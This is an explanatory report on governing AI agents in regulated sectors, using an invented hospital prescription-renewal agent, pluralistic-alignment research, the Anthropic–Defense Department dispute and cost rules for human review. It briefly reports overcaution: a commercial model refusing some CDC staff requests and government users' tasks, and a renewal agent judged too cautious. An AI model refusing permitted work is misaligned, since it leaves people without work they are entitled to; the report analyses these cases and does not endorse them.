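Singapore launched a framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and that the framework covers agents they get from others as well as those they build. A deployer in Singapore could use it to organise its controls, but would still have to find its binding duties in other laws.

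The four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which cover competition, financial services, data protection and communications, agree that existing law covers AI agents. Britain has no separate regime for them. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a shop's customer assistant that recommends products, applies discounts and arranges refunds. Data protection law could limit its automated decisions about credit. Recommending store credit or insurance could make it subject to financial regulation, and mishandling a refund could breach consumer law. If the assistant compares prices on other retailers' websites, it might count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act, and its provider would then have to assess the risk of users encountering illegal content.

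The DRCF presents its paper as a basis for discussion and not as policy, so the example doesn't establish how a regulator would decide a real case.

### Where agents strain the rules

A lawyer can read the design of fixed software and list what the program will do, but an agent chooses many of its steps while it runs. Unless someone prevents it, the shop's assistant might search rival websites only when an item is out of stock, and that step, which appears in no design document, might bring the company under online safety law. The company can limit which tools and sites the agent can reach, so that the lawyer can review a fixed list of possible actions, but it then gives up some of the flexibility it bought the agent for.

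Patient data is harder to contain when an agent writes its own messages. A conventional prescription renewal program might send a pharmacy the drug, the dose and the patient's name, but an agent could add a psychiatric diagnosis because it seemed relevant. Both HIPAA and the GDPR restrict the use of data beyond what a task needs, and under HIPAA a supplier without the right contract may not receive patient data at all. The hospital therefore needs to know which systems the agent can contact and what it puts in each message.

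The party with the duty may also lack the information to meet it. Under the AI Act, a deployer that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original supplier must normally hand over information to help, but Steptoe notes an exception for suppliers that expressly ruled out turning their system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignored such a clause could owe regulators documentation it cannot write. American banks have a milder version of the problem. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code and data, yet expects banks to have vendor products validated.

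Updates create a different problem, because evidence about one version may not hold for the next. After reviewers judged that Doctronic's agent had been too cautious in many of the cases it sent to physicians, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well improve the system, but the 91% physician agreement from the first five months was measured before any such tuning, and a less cautious version would approve cases that the old one sent to physicians.

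Some regimes let companies plan for changes in advance. The AI Act requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", but not for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes together with a device, so the manufacturer need not apply again for each one. These arrangements suit a company that controls its own model, but they help less when a hospital's supplier builds on another company's model and learns of an update only when it arrives.

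According to the DRCF, an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce an organisation's responsibility to obey the law. But autonomy can make compliance harder to prove, and proving it was already the main obstacle for many firms in Merzlova's study.

### Rules a machine can check and rules that need judgment

A machine can check a rule when every term in it corresponds to recorded data and a definite limit. For example, the hospital might let the agent renew a prescription only if the proposed dose does not exceed the drug's maximum and the patient's last blood test is no more than 365 days old. Software can apply these conditions consistently to every request.

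The check can still give a wrong answer if the data is wrong or in the wrong units. If the record gives the dose in micrograms and the limit is in milligrams, a safe dose may look a thousand times larger than it is. Software also can't fully check a rule with a clause such as "unless the clinician considers it necessary". It can confirm that a clinician approved the exception, but not that the clinician was right.

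Many of the most important duties use words such as "reasonable", "fair" or "appropriate". Under Britain's Consumer Duty, financial firms have to deliver good outcomes for their customers, and no database field records whether an outcome was good. One legal duty can combine a rule that software can check with a rule that requires judgment. An American lender that turns down a completed credit application must notify the applicant within 30 days, which software can verify from two dates. It must also give specific reasons, and someone has to judge whether "insufficient credit history" is specific enough.

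The corresponding phrase in medicine is "standard of care", which means roughly what a competent clinician would do in the circumstances. The two public bodies in the Utah dispute disagree about who should apply it. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the Medical Licensing Board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard, and the Office of AI Policy replied that Doctronic's platform was "operating safely at the standard of care".

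An agent could renew a prescription for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, within every recorded limit even though the patient's blood pressure is dangerously high. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's agent cannot measure the patient's blood pressure before renewing the drug, while a pharmacist can. However, doctors also renew prescriptions without taking a measurement, so it may be fairer to compare what the agent knows with what doctors usually know. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes this approach to a related question, whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record. It weighs the advantages of access against the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions.

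A deployer can replace part of a judgment with a rule that can be checked. For example, the hospital might bar the agent from renewing lisinopril for any patient without a blood pressure reading in the past six months. This rule would probably catch some unsafe renewals and give engineers something definite to build. But six months is the hospital's own interpretation of careful practice. A regulator or court could decide that a particular patient needed a reading last week, and the hospital would have a weak defence even if it had always followed its own rule.

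Turning every standard into a number would also have a drawback, because companies would know exactly how far they could go, even where going that far does harm that nobody foresaw. Words like "reasonable" are harder to build into software, but they let a regulator deal with cases the drafters didn't foresee.

### From duty to evidence

Four duties at the invented hospital show how the evidence differs. The disclosure duty copies a term of the Utah agreement, which requires Doctronic to tell users that they are dealing with AI, how their data will be used and where they can complain. Users must acknowledge this disclosure before the agent does anything else.

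| Duty | Control | Evidence an auditor would accept | What could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew certain drugs only after a recent blood test (hospital policy) | A pre-action check compares the date of the last test with the limit for that drug | The dated rule, the test date behind each renewal, and results from planted cases with old or missing tests | The drug list is out of date, or the record shows a test that never took place |
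| Tell patients they are dealing with AI (a term like Utah's) | The software asks no questions until the patient acknowledges the notice | Each version of the notice, with the times of acknowledgements | Patients whose pharmacies file the request never see the notice |
| Restrict and record the use of patient data (HIPAA) | Each tool receives only listed data, and only suppliers with signed contracts receive any | The contracts, the list of data for each tool, and records of what the agent sent | The agent puts a diagnosis in a free-text message |
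| Renew only when clinically appropriate (standard of care) | The agent passes unclear cases to clinicians, and independent clinicians review a sample of the rest | Reviewers' written reasons, their disagreements, and follow-up of patients | Reviewers agree out of habit, or the record lacks a fact that mattered |

Compliance with the blood-test rule is the easiest to show, because software can test all 365,000 of the year's requests. Checking the standard of care requires someone to read cases, so the hospital can check only a sample. If 1% of renewals were inappropriate, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Reviewers would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and they might still fail to recognise it as inappropriate.

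The Utah agreement shows what a regulator may ask for. Each month Doctronic must report how many renewals its agent accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also supply complaints and redacted excerpts from a random selection of successful and unsuccessful cases. If it fails to meet its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses and normal licensing enforcement can resume.

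About three months into the pilot, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded two monthly reports and no serious safety incidents. An outside team that attacked the system had found potential weaknesses, which the Office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The absence of incidents is only modestly reassuring, because physicians were still authorising every renewal and Doctronic has to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of. A patient who falls ill and sees another doctor may never tell the company. The hospital in the example could detect more of these outcomes, because it would see many of its patients again and could compare their later records with the agent's decisions.

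### Whether clearer rules slow deployment or make it possible

Businesses often complain more about unclear rules than about strict ones. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), an American trade group, told the government that supervisors interpret risk guidance inconsistently and that the resulting uncertainty is a barrier. Companies and others that the DRCF consulted asked regulators to clarify how existing rules apply when agents act for consumers.

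The EU's experience supports this complaint. When it amended the AI Act, the EU acknowledged that delays in standards and national arrangements had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The burden grew because companies had to prepare for the Act's duties without knowing what would count as meeting them, not because the duties had become stricter.

Others think the duties themselves are the problem. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the July amendments mostly delayed the problem. If so, a complete set of standards would not help much, because companies would only have a clearer idea of costs they can't justify.

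Both complaints can be right because clarity and strictness are different things. Utah's licensing law was clear enough, but it kept software from renewing prescriptions. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that companies apply for relief either because the law is ambiguous or because it forbids what they want to do. An official explanation could be enough for the first group, while the second needs the state to change or suspend a rule.

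Leaving agents out of a rule doesn't necessarily make them easier to deploy. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the federal guidance left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. A bold bank may welcome that freedom, but a compliance officer at a cautious bank has no rule to cite when approving an agent and may find it safer to refuse. State attorneys general have a different objection, that AI threatens the financial system. They warned Congress about this in September, and Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that kept agents out of their guidance.

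Clear rules seem most likely to speed deployment when they permit an action on conditions that a company can afford to meet. The evidence is thin, since most of it comes from companies and trade groups that would presumably prefer clear, light rules to clear, strict ones. The EU's delay may provide a better test. If strictness was the main obstacle, companies would probably use the time before December 2027 to deploy agents for Annex III purposes, whereas more of them would wait for the standards if the main obstacle was uncertainty. The test is imperfect because strict rules could still deter deployment during the delay. A hospital that signs a five-year contract in 2026, for example, knows that the duties will take effect before the contract ends.

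## Deciding whose values the agent follows

The law leaves a hospital many choices. The invented hospital, for example, may often be free to choose whether to switch a patient from a brand-name drug to a cheaper generic with the same active ingredient, but its agent has to do one or the other every time. Asking the software company for an agent that is "aligned with human values" doesn't settle the matter, because the people concerned want different things. A patient may want the tablets they have taken for years, while their doctor mainly wants to hear about any change. The hospital wants to spend less on drugs. The provider wants one product it can sell to many hospitals, and doesn't want customers to use it for anything disgraceful. The public has an interest too, most obviously with antibiotics, which stay effective for longer if doctors prescribe them sparingly, whatever the individual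 patient would like.

The usual training methods don't resolve these differences. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this fits a model to the average preference and treats differences between people as noise. An average may be good enough for choosing a tone of voice, but many actions require choosing between options that can't be averaged, such as a brand-name tablet and a generic one, so some people won't get the option they prefer.

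A usable instruction has to specify whose wishes determine a particular action and what the agent should do when someone else objects. An instruction to "be loyal", which is roughly what agency law requires of a human representative, leaves out whom the agent should be loyal to.

### Values at several levels

*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, sorts values into three levels. The macro level contains universal principles, such as avoiding harm and protecting rights. The meso level contains the values of a country, culture or industry, and the micro level contains those of a single organisation and its specific task. Higher levels constrain lower ones, so a company's goals can't justify breaking its country's law.

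They argue that the more specialised an agent is, the more levels of values it must satisfy at once. A general-purpose agent can start with universal values alone. The hospital's renewal agent must avoid harming patients, respect American privacy law and medical norms, and keep to the hospital's drug list and budget.

This claim is plausible as a count of norms, but it is based on reasoning and examples, not measurements of how agents perform. It also doesn't show that specialised agents are harder to get right. The renewal agent takes only a few kinds of action, and the hospital can write down most of the norms that apply to them. A general assistant may have to guess which country's or profession's norms a user expects. If a hospital uses that assistant for renewals, it has to meet the hospital's norms too, so where an agent works probably matters more than how general its design is.

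Ranking the levels settles some conflicts. Zeng and colleagues cite a system that Amazon built to screen job applicants and later abandoned. The system discriminated against women, and equality law clearly outranks an employer's wish to sort CVs quickly. The ranking is less useful when both values are at the same level. If a patient asks for an early refill of sleeping tablets, respect for the patient's choice conflicts with concern for the patient's safety, and both are universal principles. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge conflicts across levels, such as between a national demand for transparency and an organisation's need for privacy.

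The survey deliberately leaves out individuals' values. This is a serious gap for an agent that renews prescriptions, because the scheme does not account for a patient who refuses generic drugs.

### Proposals for handling disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways in which a model could respect disagreement. They call the first Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. This approach suits advice. For example, if a patient asks whether to switch to a generic drug, the agent could explain why many patients do and why some don't.

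Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice gives a fringe opinion the same standing as a well-supported one. Models that offer several viewpoints have become simpler to build. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several models trained on particular communities and another that summarised their views, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to produce the different viewpoints. But even if an agent describes three options to a patient, it can carry out only one of them.

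Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully follows the value or perspective someone selects. Sorensen and colleagues formalize this as a model that receives a question and an attribute, and must give a response consistent with that attribute. The attribute could be "choose the cheapest equivalent drug" or "keep this patient on the brand they know". Superego, a system that lets people select rule sets for an agent, applies a similar idea to actions. Steering works badly when the attribute is too broad. If an agent is told only that a patient is 70 years old and Polish, it learns almost nothing about what that patient thinks of generic drugs and may rely on a stereotype.

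Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. P_M(y | x), the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, should be about equal to P_G(y | x), the share of population G that gives that answer. This is useful for predicting how a population would answer a survey, but the model will also repeat a harmful opinion in proportion to its popularity.

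The three aims can lead to different behaviour on the same question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would set out the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving them unchanged. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first would argue consistently from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents held the three positions, a distributional model would give the answers in those proportions.

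Wu and Bodhwani add that a developer must also specify whose views count as the standard, because a model can match a population's overall views while misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second favour option A. A model that swaps these figures still correctly predicts 50% support overall, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. A hospital that serves two communities could miss this error if it checked only the totals.

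Another approach is public deliberation, in which people propose and debate the rules before anyone trains or configures the model. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that had broad support across groups with different opinions. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own rules, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

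Rules that come from the public have a claim to legitimacy that a company's own rules lack. However, the participants voted on short statements without discussing them in depth. The organisers also left out statements that divided people, which is sensible if the aim is a widely acceptable chatbot, but it meant they avoided the hardest disagreements. A hospital could ask a panel of patients and staff whether its agent should substitute generic drugs by default. The panel might well choose a better default than the finance department would, but the patients on the losing side would still disagree with it.

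### A worked example: substituting generic drugs

Suppose that all 1,000 of the invented hospital's daily requests are for brand-name drugs with a generic equivalent. Suppose also that 60% of patients accept automatic substitution, and would rather have the cheaper drug, while 40% refuse it. The number of patients treated against their wishes depends on the method:

| What the agent does | Patients treated against their wishes each day |
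|---|---|
| Substitutes for everyone | 400 |
| Substitutes for nobody | 600 |
| Substitutes for a random 60% | 480 |
| Follows each patient's recorded choice, with 10% of records wrong | 100 |

The third method matches the population's distribution exactly, since 60% of patients want the generic and 60% get it. But the agent gives the generic to 240 people who refuse it (0.6 × 400) and withholds it from 240 who want it (0.4 × 600). That is 480 patients whose preference is not followed, compared with 400 if everyone got the generic. Distributional pluralism is therefore a poor aim for an agent that acts on individuals, though it is reasonable for a model that predicts opinions. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn against randomness where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

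Individual settings do much better, and would beat the best single policy as long as fewer than 40% of the records were wrong. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, the 100 remaining errors consist of 40 patients who receive a generic they had refused and 60 who receive a brand-name drug they didn't need. The hospital may care more about the 40 unwanted substitutions, in which case it could have the agent confirm the choice before a patient's first substitution.

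No setting can resolve a conflict between a patient's choice and the hospital's drug list. Of the 400 patients who refuse generics, 360 have correct records. If the list excludes the brand-name version for a quarter of those 360, the agent will handle 90 conflicts a day in which it has accurate information about both the patient's preference and the hospital's rules. Better preference data can't resolve these, so someone has to decide whether a patient's wish can override the list and, if so, for which reasons. A bad reaction to an inactive ingredient in the generic seems a stronger reason than loyalty to a brand.

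### How well models follow different groups

Individual settings work only if the agent follows them, and the evidence on whether models follow particular groups' values is mixed. Sorensen and colleagues presented early evidence, partly from their own experiments, that standard alignment training may make a model's answers match the spread of views in a population less closely. If so, a model that seems polite and agreeable could represent fewer people than it did before that training.

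The language of a request can also matter. In one study that Zeng and colleagues describe, models prompted in English leaned towards what psychologists call masculine values, such as competition and achievement. German prompts produced a stronger leaning towards long-term goals and indulgence, and the results for Chinese prompts fell in between. In another study, models recognised that cultures differ but favoured long-term goals whatever the language. These were older models, and newer ones may behave differently. If such leanings carried over into actions, the hospital's agent might treat Spanish-speaking and English-speaking patients differently under the same written policy. The hospital could check by giving the agent the same requests in both languages.

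Most of this research concerns opinions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods that adapt a model to a person or group using little information, but the two widely used tests of whether a model matches a population both consist of opinion survey questions. A model that correctly predicts what older Americans think about health care might still handle their prescriptions badly.

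Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found that only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real human group to compare the model with. Most of the 29 concerned steering a model toward particular views or matching a group's spread of opinion. None tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, which a hospital would want to know before letting an agent advise patients from a minority community. When someone names a group, a model can also change its answers without becoming more accurate about that group, so the change is weak evidence that the model represents the group's views.

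Organisations differ in their values too, and testing a model's outputs may not reveal whose values it has picked up. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models reach decisions with how particular organisations reach them. In one field, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding. Suppose two renewal agents both agree with 95% of a hospital's past decisions, one because it weighs clinical risk as the clinicians do and the other because it has learned to favour cheap drugs. They would look the same until the cheaper drug was the riskier one, so the hospital would need to test them on such cases to tell them apart.

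### Sorting the hospital's values

A deployer can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding the important questions itself and leaving the model less to infer. It can sort the choices its agent will face into fixed limits, which no user can change; defaults, which apply unless an authorised person changes them; and preferences, which belong to the individual. For the invented hospital, part of the result might look like this:

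| Choice | Class | Who sets it | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing opioids | Fixed limit: never without a clinician | Medical director, within the law | Nobody, for a single request |
| Substituting a generic | Default: substitute | Pharmacy committee, including patients | The patient, if the brand is on the drug list |
| Length of a renewal | Default: 90 days | Pharmacy committee | The patient's clinician |
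| Language and timing of messages | Preference | The patient | The patient |

A hospital can easily put a rule in the wrong class. If it makes every rule a fixed limit, clinicians will spend time on harmless exceptions or find ways around the agent. If it makes safety rules into preferences, a persuasive patient can talk the agent out of them. Defaults need particular care because many people never change a setting. A default of "substitute" will in effect decide for most patients, including some who would have refused if asked.

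The hospital must also name someone to resolve conflicts between entries. For example, the duty pharmacist could rule on conflicts between a patient's wish and the drug list by the end of the next working day. The agent also needs an instruction for the meantime, since doing nothing could leave a patient without medicine. It might renew the patient's current drug for seven days.

At 5 minutes each, the 90 daily conflicts would take the pharmacist seven and a half hours, which is a full-time job. Recording the reasons for every decision can reduce this workload. If the records show that 60 of the 90 conflicts involve patients who reacted badly to a generic, and that the pharmacist always allows the brand-name drug, the committee can turn the exception into a rule. The remaining 30 would take two and a half hours. Patients can also use the records to challenge a refusal, and a new pharmacist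 can use them to decide similar cases consistently.

None of this guarantees good values. A committee of only hospital managers could follow the procedure and still put savings ahead of patients every time. Who sits on the committee probably matters at least as much as how engineers encode its decisions.

### When a provider's limits conflict with a deployer's aims

The provider can also impose its own values through its contract or the model's training. The best-documented conflict over a provider's values is between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War.

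The main record of the facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Department's work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

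The company's chief executive gave its reasons in February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle, arguing that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to run them, though he said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He accepted that the Department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the change.

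The Department saw the restrictions as a private company's attempt to control military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic's terms would restrict the Department more than the law did, and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. According to Michael, Anthropic said in a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic later confirmed it did not object to that use.

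The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can create an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This concern also applies well outside the military. For example, a hospital would reasonably worry about a renewal agent whose supplier could forbid some category of treatment halfway through a contract.

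When Anthropic kept its two limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different statutes. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Department was free to choose its own suppliers. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under a 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found "ample support" for the Department's view of the risk and thought the Department had acted because of a contract term, not the company's opinions on regulation.

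On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree. The Department didn't wait for the outcome and had nearly finished moving its classified work to other suppliers by September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

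The two rulings emphasised different kinds of limit. The district court noted that the usage policy was only a contract term, that Anthropic could not enforce it technically, and that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude itself, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both can be true, because a contract term works only if the customer complies, while a refusal learned in training takes effect whether or not the customer agreed to it.

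Limits of the second kind affected the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and the district court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. A deployer can check for both kinds of limit before signing a contract by reading the usage policy and testing the agent on real tasks, including ones it might refuse. It can also agree with the vendor on who grants exceptions and how quickly.

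### Whether conflicts of value often block deployment

Few businesses want to build weapons or monitor a population, and their agents may seldom face a moral question that law or company policy hasn't already settled. A bank's agent, for example, can follow the bank's credit policy within the limits set by law. Even generic substitution leaves less to the agent's judgment than in the worked example. American state laws determine when a pharmacist may or must substitute a generic drug, the prescriber can usually forbid it, and some states require the patient's consent.

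Companies tend to treat differences in values as differences in rules. Zeng and colleagues describe how Huawei prepared its health research platform for several countries by publishing guides to complying with those countries' privacy and industry regulations. Amodei's statement also partly supports the objection. He said that, as far as Anthropic knew, its two limits had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude. The limits became a barrier when the Department insisted on removing them.

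However, by demanding "all lawful uses", the Department was in effect claiming that the law settles such questions, and Anthropic rejected that claim. The company objected that existing law permits too much surveillance. Pointing to the law can't resolve a disagreement about whether the law is adequate. In Utah, likewise, relaxing the licensing rules did not persuade the Medical Licensing Board.

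There seems to be no survey of how often conflicts of value stop a project, but the objection is probably right about most of what agents do at work. The invented hospital's agent would handle at least 910 of its 1,000 daily requests without any conflict between a patient and the drug list. The conflicts that stop a deployment seem more likely to come from an outside party, such as a supplier or a professional body, whose agreement the deployer had taken for granted. Showing these parties the table of limits and defaults before launch would take the hospital little effort.

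## Deciding which actions need human approval

The hypothetical hospital has already ruled that its agent may never renew an opioid without a clinician. For other drugs, it must decide whether a clinician approves each renewal in advance, checks a sample afterwards, or doesn't review them at all. Requiring approval for every renewal can use up all the time the agent was supposed to save, and people who approve hundreds of similar requests tend to read them less carefully. The hospital needs to know which actions a person should review and how many mistakes that person is likely to catch.

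### Autonomy and the power to act

An agent that works alone may pose little danger if it can't change anything important. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore rate agents separately on autonomy and on agency, by which they mean how much an agent can see and change.

| Level | Autonomy: what the person does | Agency: what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands each sub-task | Work only from the material it receives |
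| 2 | Works back and forth with the agent | Use safe internal tools, such as a form checker |
| 3 | Confirms the agent's plan | Read outside sources without changing them |
| 4 | Approves consequential actions | Make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Watches, and can step in | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

One of their examples is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It has high autonomy, but a bad briefing doesn't change any official record. Another agent can send formal notices, but only when an official tells it to. A regulated organisation can often accept either design, because the first agent can do little damage and the second does nothing on its own.

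The hardest agents to approve are near the top of both scales, such as one that carries out a whole procurement and writes to official records at every step. Nobody checks its actions before they take effect, and undoing a mistake may require a formal cancellation or an appeal. The organisation depends almost entirely on the agent being right, and the law may require a person to make the decision anyway. Safin and Balta illustrate this trade-off with curves that contain no data, so a hospital can't use them to determine how much autonomy is too much.

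People can also disagree about what is easy to undo. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent emails incoming documents to the responsible department, and they count this as reversible because the recipient can notice a misdirected document. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Both classifications are reasonable, since a colleague can send a document back, but the sender can't take back an email that a customer has read. A prescription renewal can even change level during the day. The pharmacy can cancel it until the patient collects the drug, but nobody can undo it after the patient has taken the tablets.

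### How organisations limit agents

The simplest restriction is read-only access, which lets an agent look things up but not act. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported that all the wholesale firms in a May survey limited agents to read-only access, as did 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms. Another 5% of retailers let agents act with human approval, and 15% of construction firms gave agents no access. No firm in the survey allowed fully autonomous action.

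PYMNTS surveyed only 60 technology executives, all at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, so the 5% may well represent a single retailer. The results also differ sharply from Caylent's, where most leaders said they already ran agents autonomously. The difference is probably because the two surveys covered different kinds of agent.

Hospitals also seem cautious, though the survey data are weak. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, 75% of health system leaders said they relied on people to validate AI outputs, while 12.5% said fully autonomous AI had given them the most value so far. All the published percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been as few as eight respondents. In October 2026, technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other health systems described AI uses they still refuse to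 deploy (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*). Refusal goes further than requiring approval, because the hospital doesn't use the tool for that purpose even if people could check it.

Organisations that let an agent do more than look up information often have it prepare drafts. The agent creates a pending payment or prescription, and nothing happens until a person releases it. Safin and Balta call this write staging. If the draft is wrong, the person discards it and the official record stays unchanged.

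Another common restriction is a limit on amounts. A bank might let an agent refund up to $50 and send anything larger to an employee. The payment tool should enforce the limit itself, because a model can fail to follow an instruction, but the tool will reject any oversized refund. The bank would also need a daily limit on total refunds, or the agent could send one customer forty refunds of $50.

A delay before an irreversible act gives people time to intervene. For example, the hospital could hold each renewal for two hours before sending it to the pharmacy. The delay helps only if somebody reviews the waiting renewals, and a patient who has run out of insulin may not be able to wait.

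Banks and insurers often automate routine cases and send unusual ones to a person. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of Taktile, which sells software for such decisions, described the practice to Mills (2026) in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*. Firms typically start with a narrow group of simple cases and add more as the agent proves accurate. Wehmeyer warned that a firm can automate a growing share of its cases while its results get worse, if the system starts approving bad loans. Safin and Balta's document-sorting agent also received less human review as its accuracy improved. An expert originally had to confirm every destination, but later experts checked only the documents that the software was unsure about.

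All of these arrangements require someone to decide where the limit goes. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) advises banks to consider the consequences of errors as well as what an agent can do. A simple calculation can make this advice more precise.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing an action before it runs is worthwhile when:

*chance the action is wrong × loss if it is wrong × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review*

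Suppose a clinician's time costs the hospital $120 an hour and a careful review takes three minutes, so each review costs $6. (The review takes a minute longer than the quick approval in the earlier example because the clinician opens the patient's record.) If 1% of renewals of some drug are wrong, each error causes an average loss of $2,000, and clinicians catch 80% of errors, then each review prevents an average loss of $16 (0.01 × $2,000 × 0.80), so the hospital should review these renewals. If the average loss per error is only $200, a review prevents a loss of $1.60 and isn't worth $6. Reviews save more than they cost when the average loss per error is above $750.

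A review can be justified even when errors are rare. If one action in 10,000 is wrong and each error causes a $1 million loss, a review that catches 80% of errors prevents an average loss of $80 per action.

Reviewers also stop some actions that were fine. If clinicians wrongly stop 10% of good renewals and each false alarm costs $20 to sort out, false alarms add about $2 to the cost of a review (0.99 × 0.10 × $20). The $2,000 case still easily justifies review, but the break-even loss rises to about $1,000.

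The rule compares reviewing an agent's action with letting it through, but doesn't establish whether the agent should do the task at all. At $2,000 an error, a reviewed renewal costs $6 for the review plus $4 for the errors that the clinician misses (0.01 × $2,000 × 0.20). But clinicians could write the renewal themselves in the same three minutes. So even if the agent were free, the reviewed agent would be better only if clinicians working alone made errors in more than 1 in 500 renewals, costing more than $4 per renewal on average.

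The loss is usually the hardest figure to estimate, and many people would object to putting a price on a patient's health, but a rough figure is often enough. Any sensible valuation would put the loss from an error that could kill someone far above $750, and the loss from a reminder sent at the wrong hour far below it. The law can also require a licensed person to approve the action, regardless of cost. Anyone who believes, as Utah's Medical Licensing Board does, that every refill needs a clinician's judgment will not accept a calculation that treats the clinician only as a way to catch errors.

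### How many reviews people can do

At three minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 daily requests would take 50 hours, the work of nearly seven full-time clinicians. The requests took just as long without the agent, so carefully reviewing every one would save no time. Reviewing 150 requests would take 7.5 hours, about one clinician's day.

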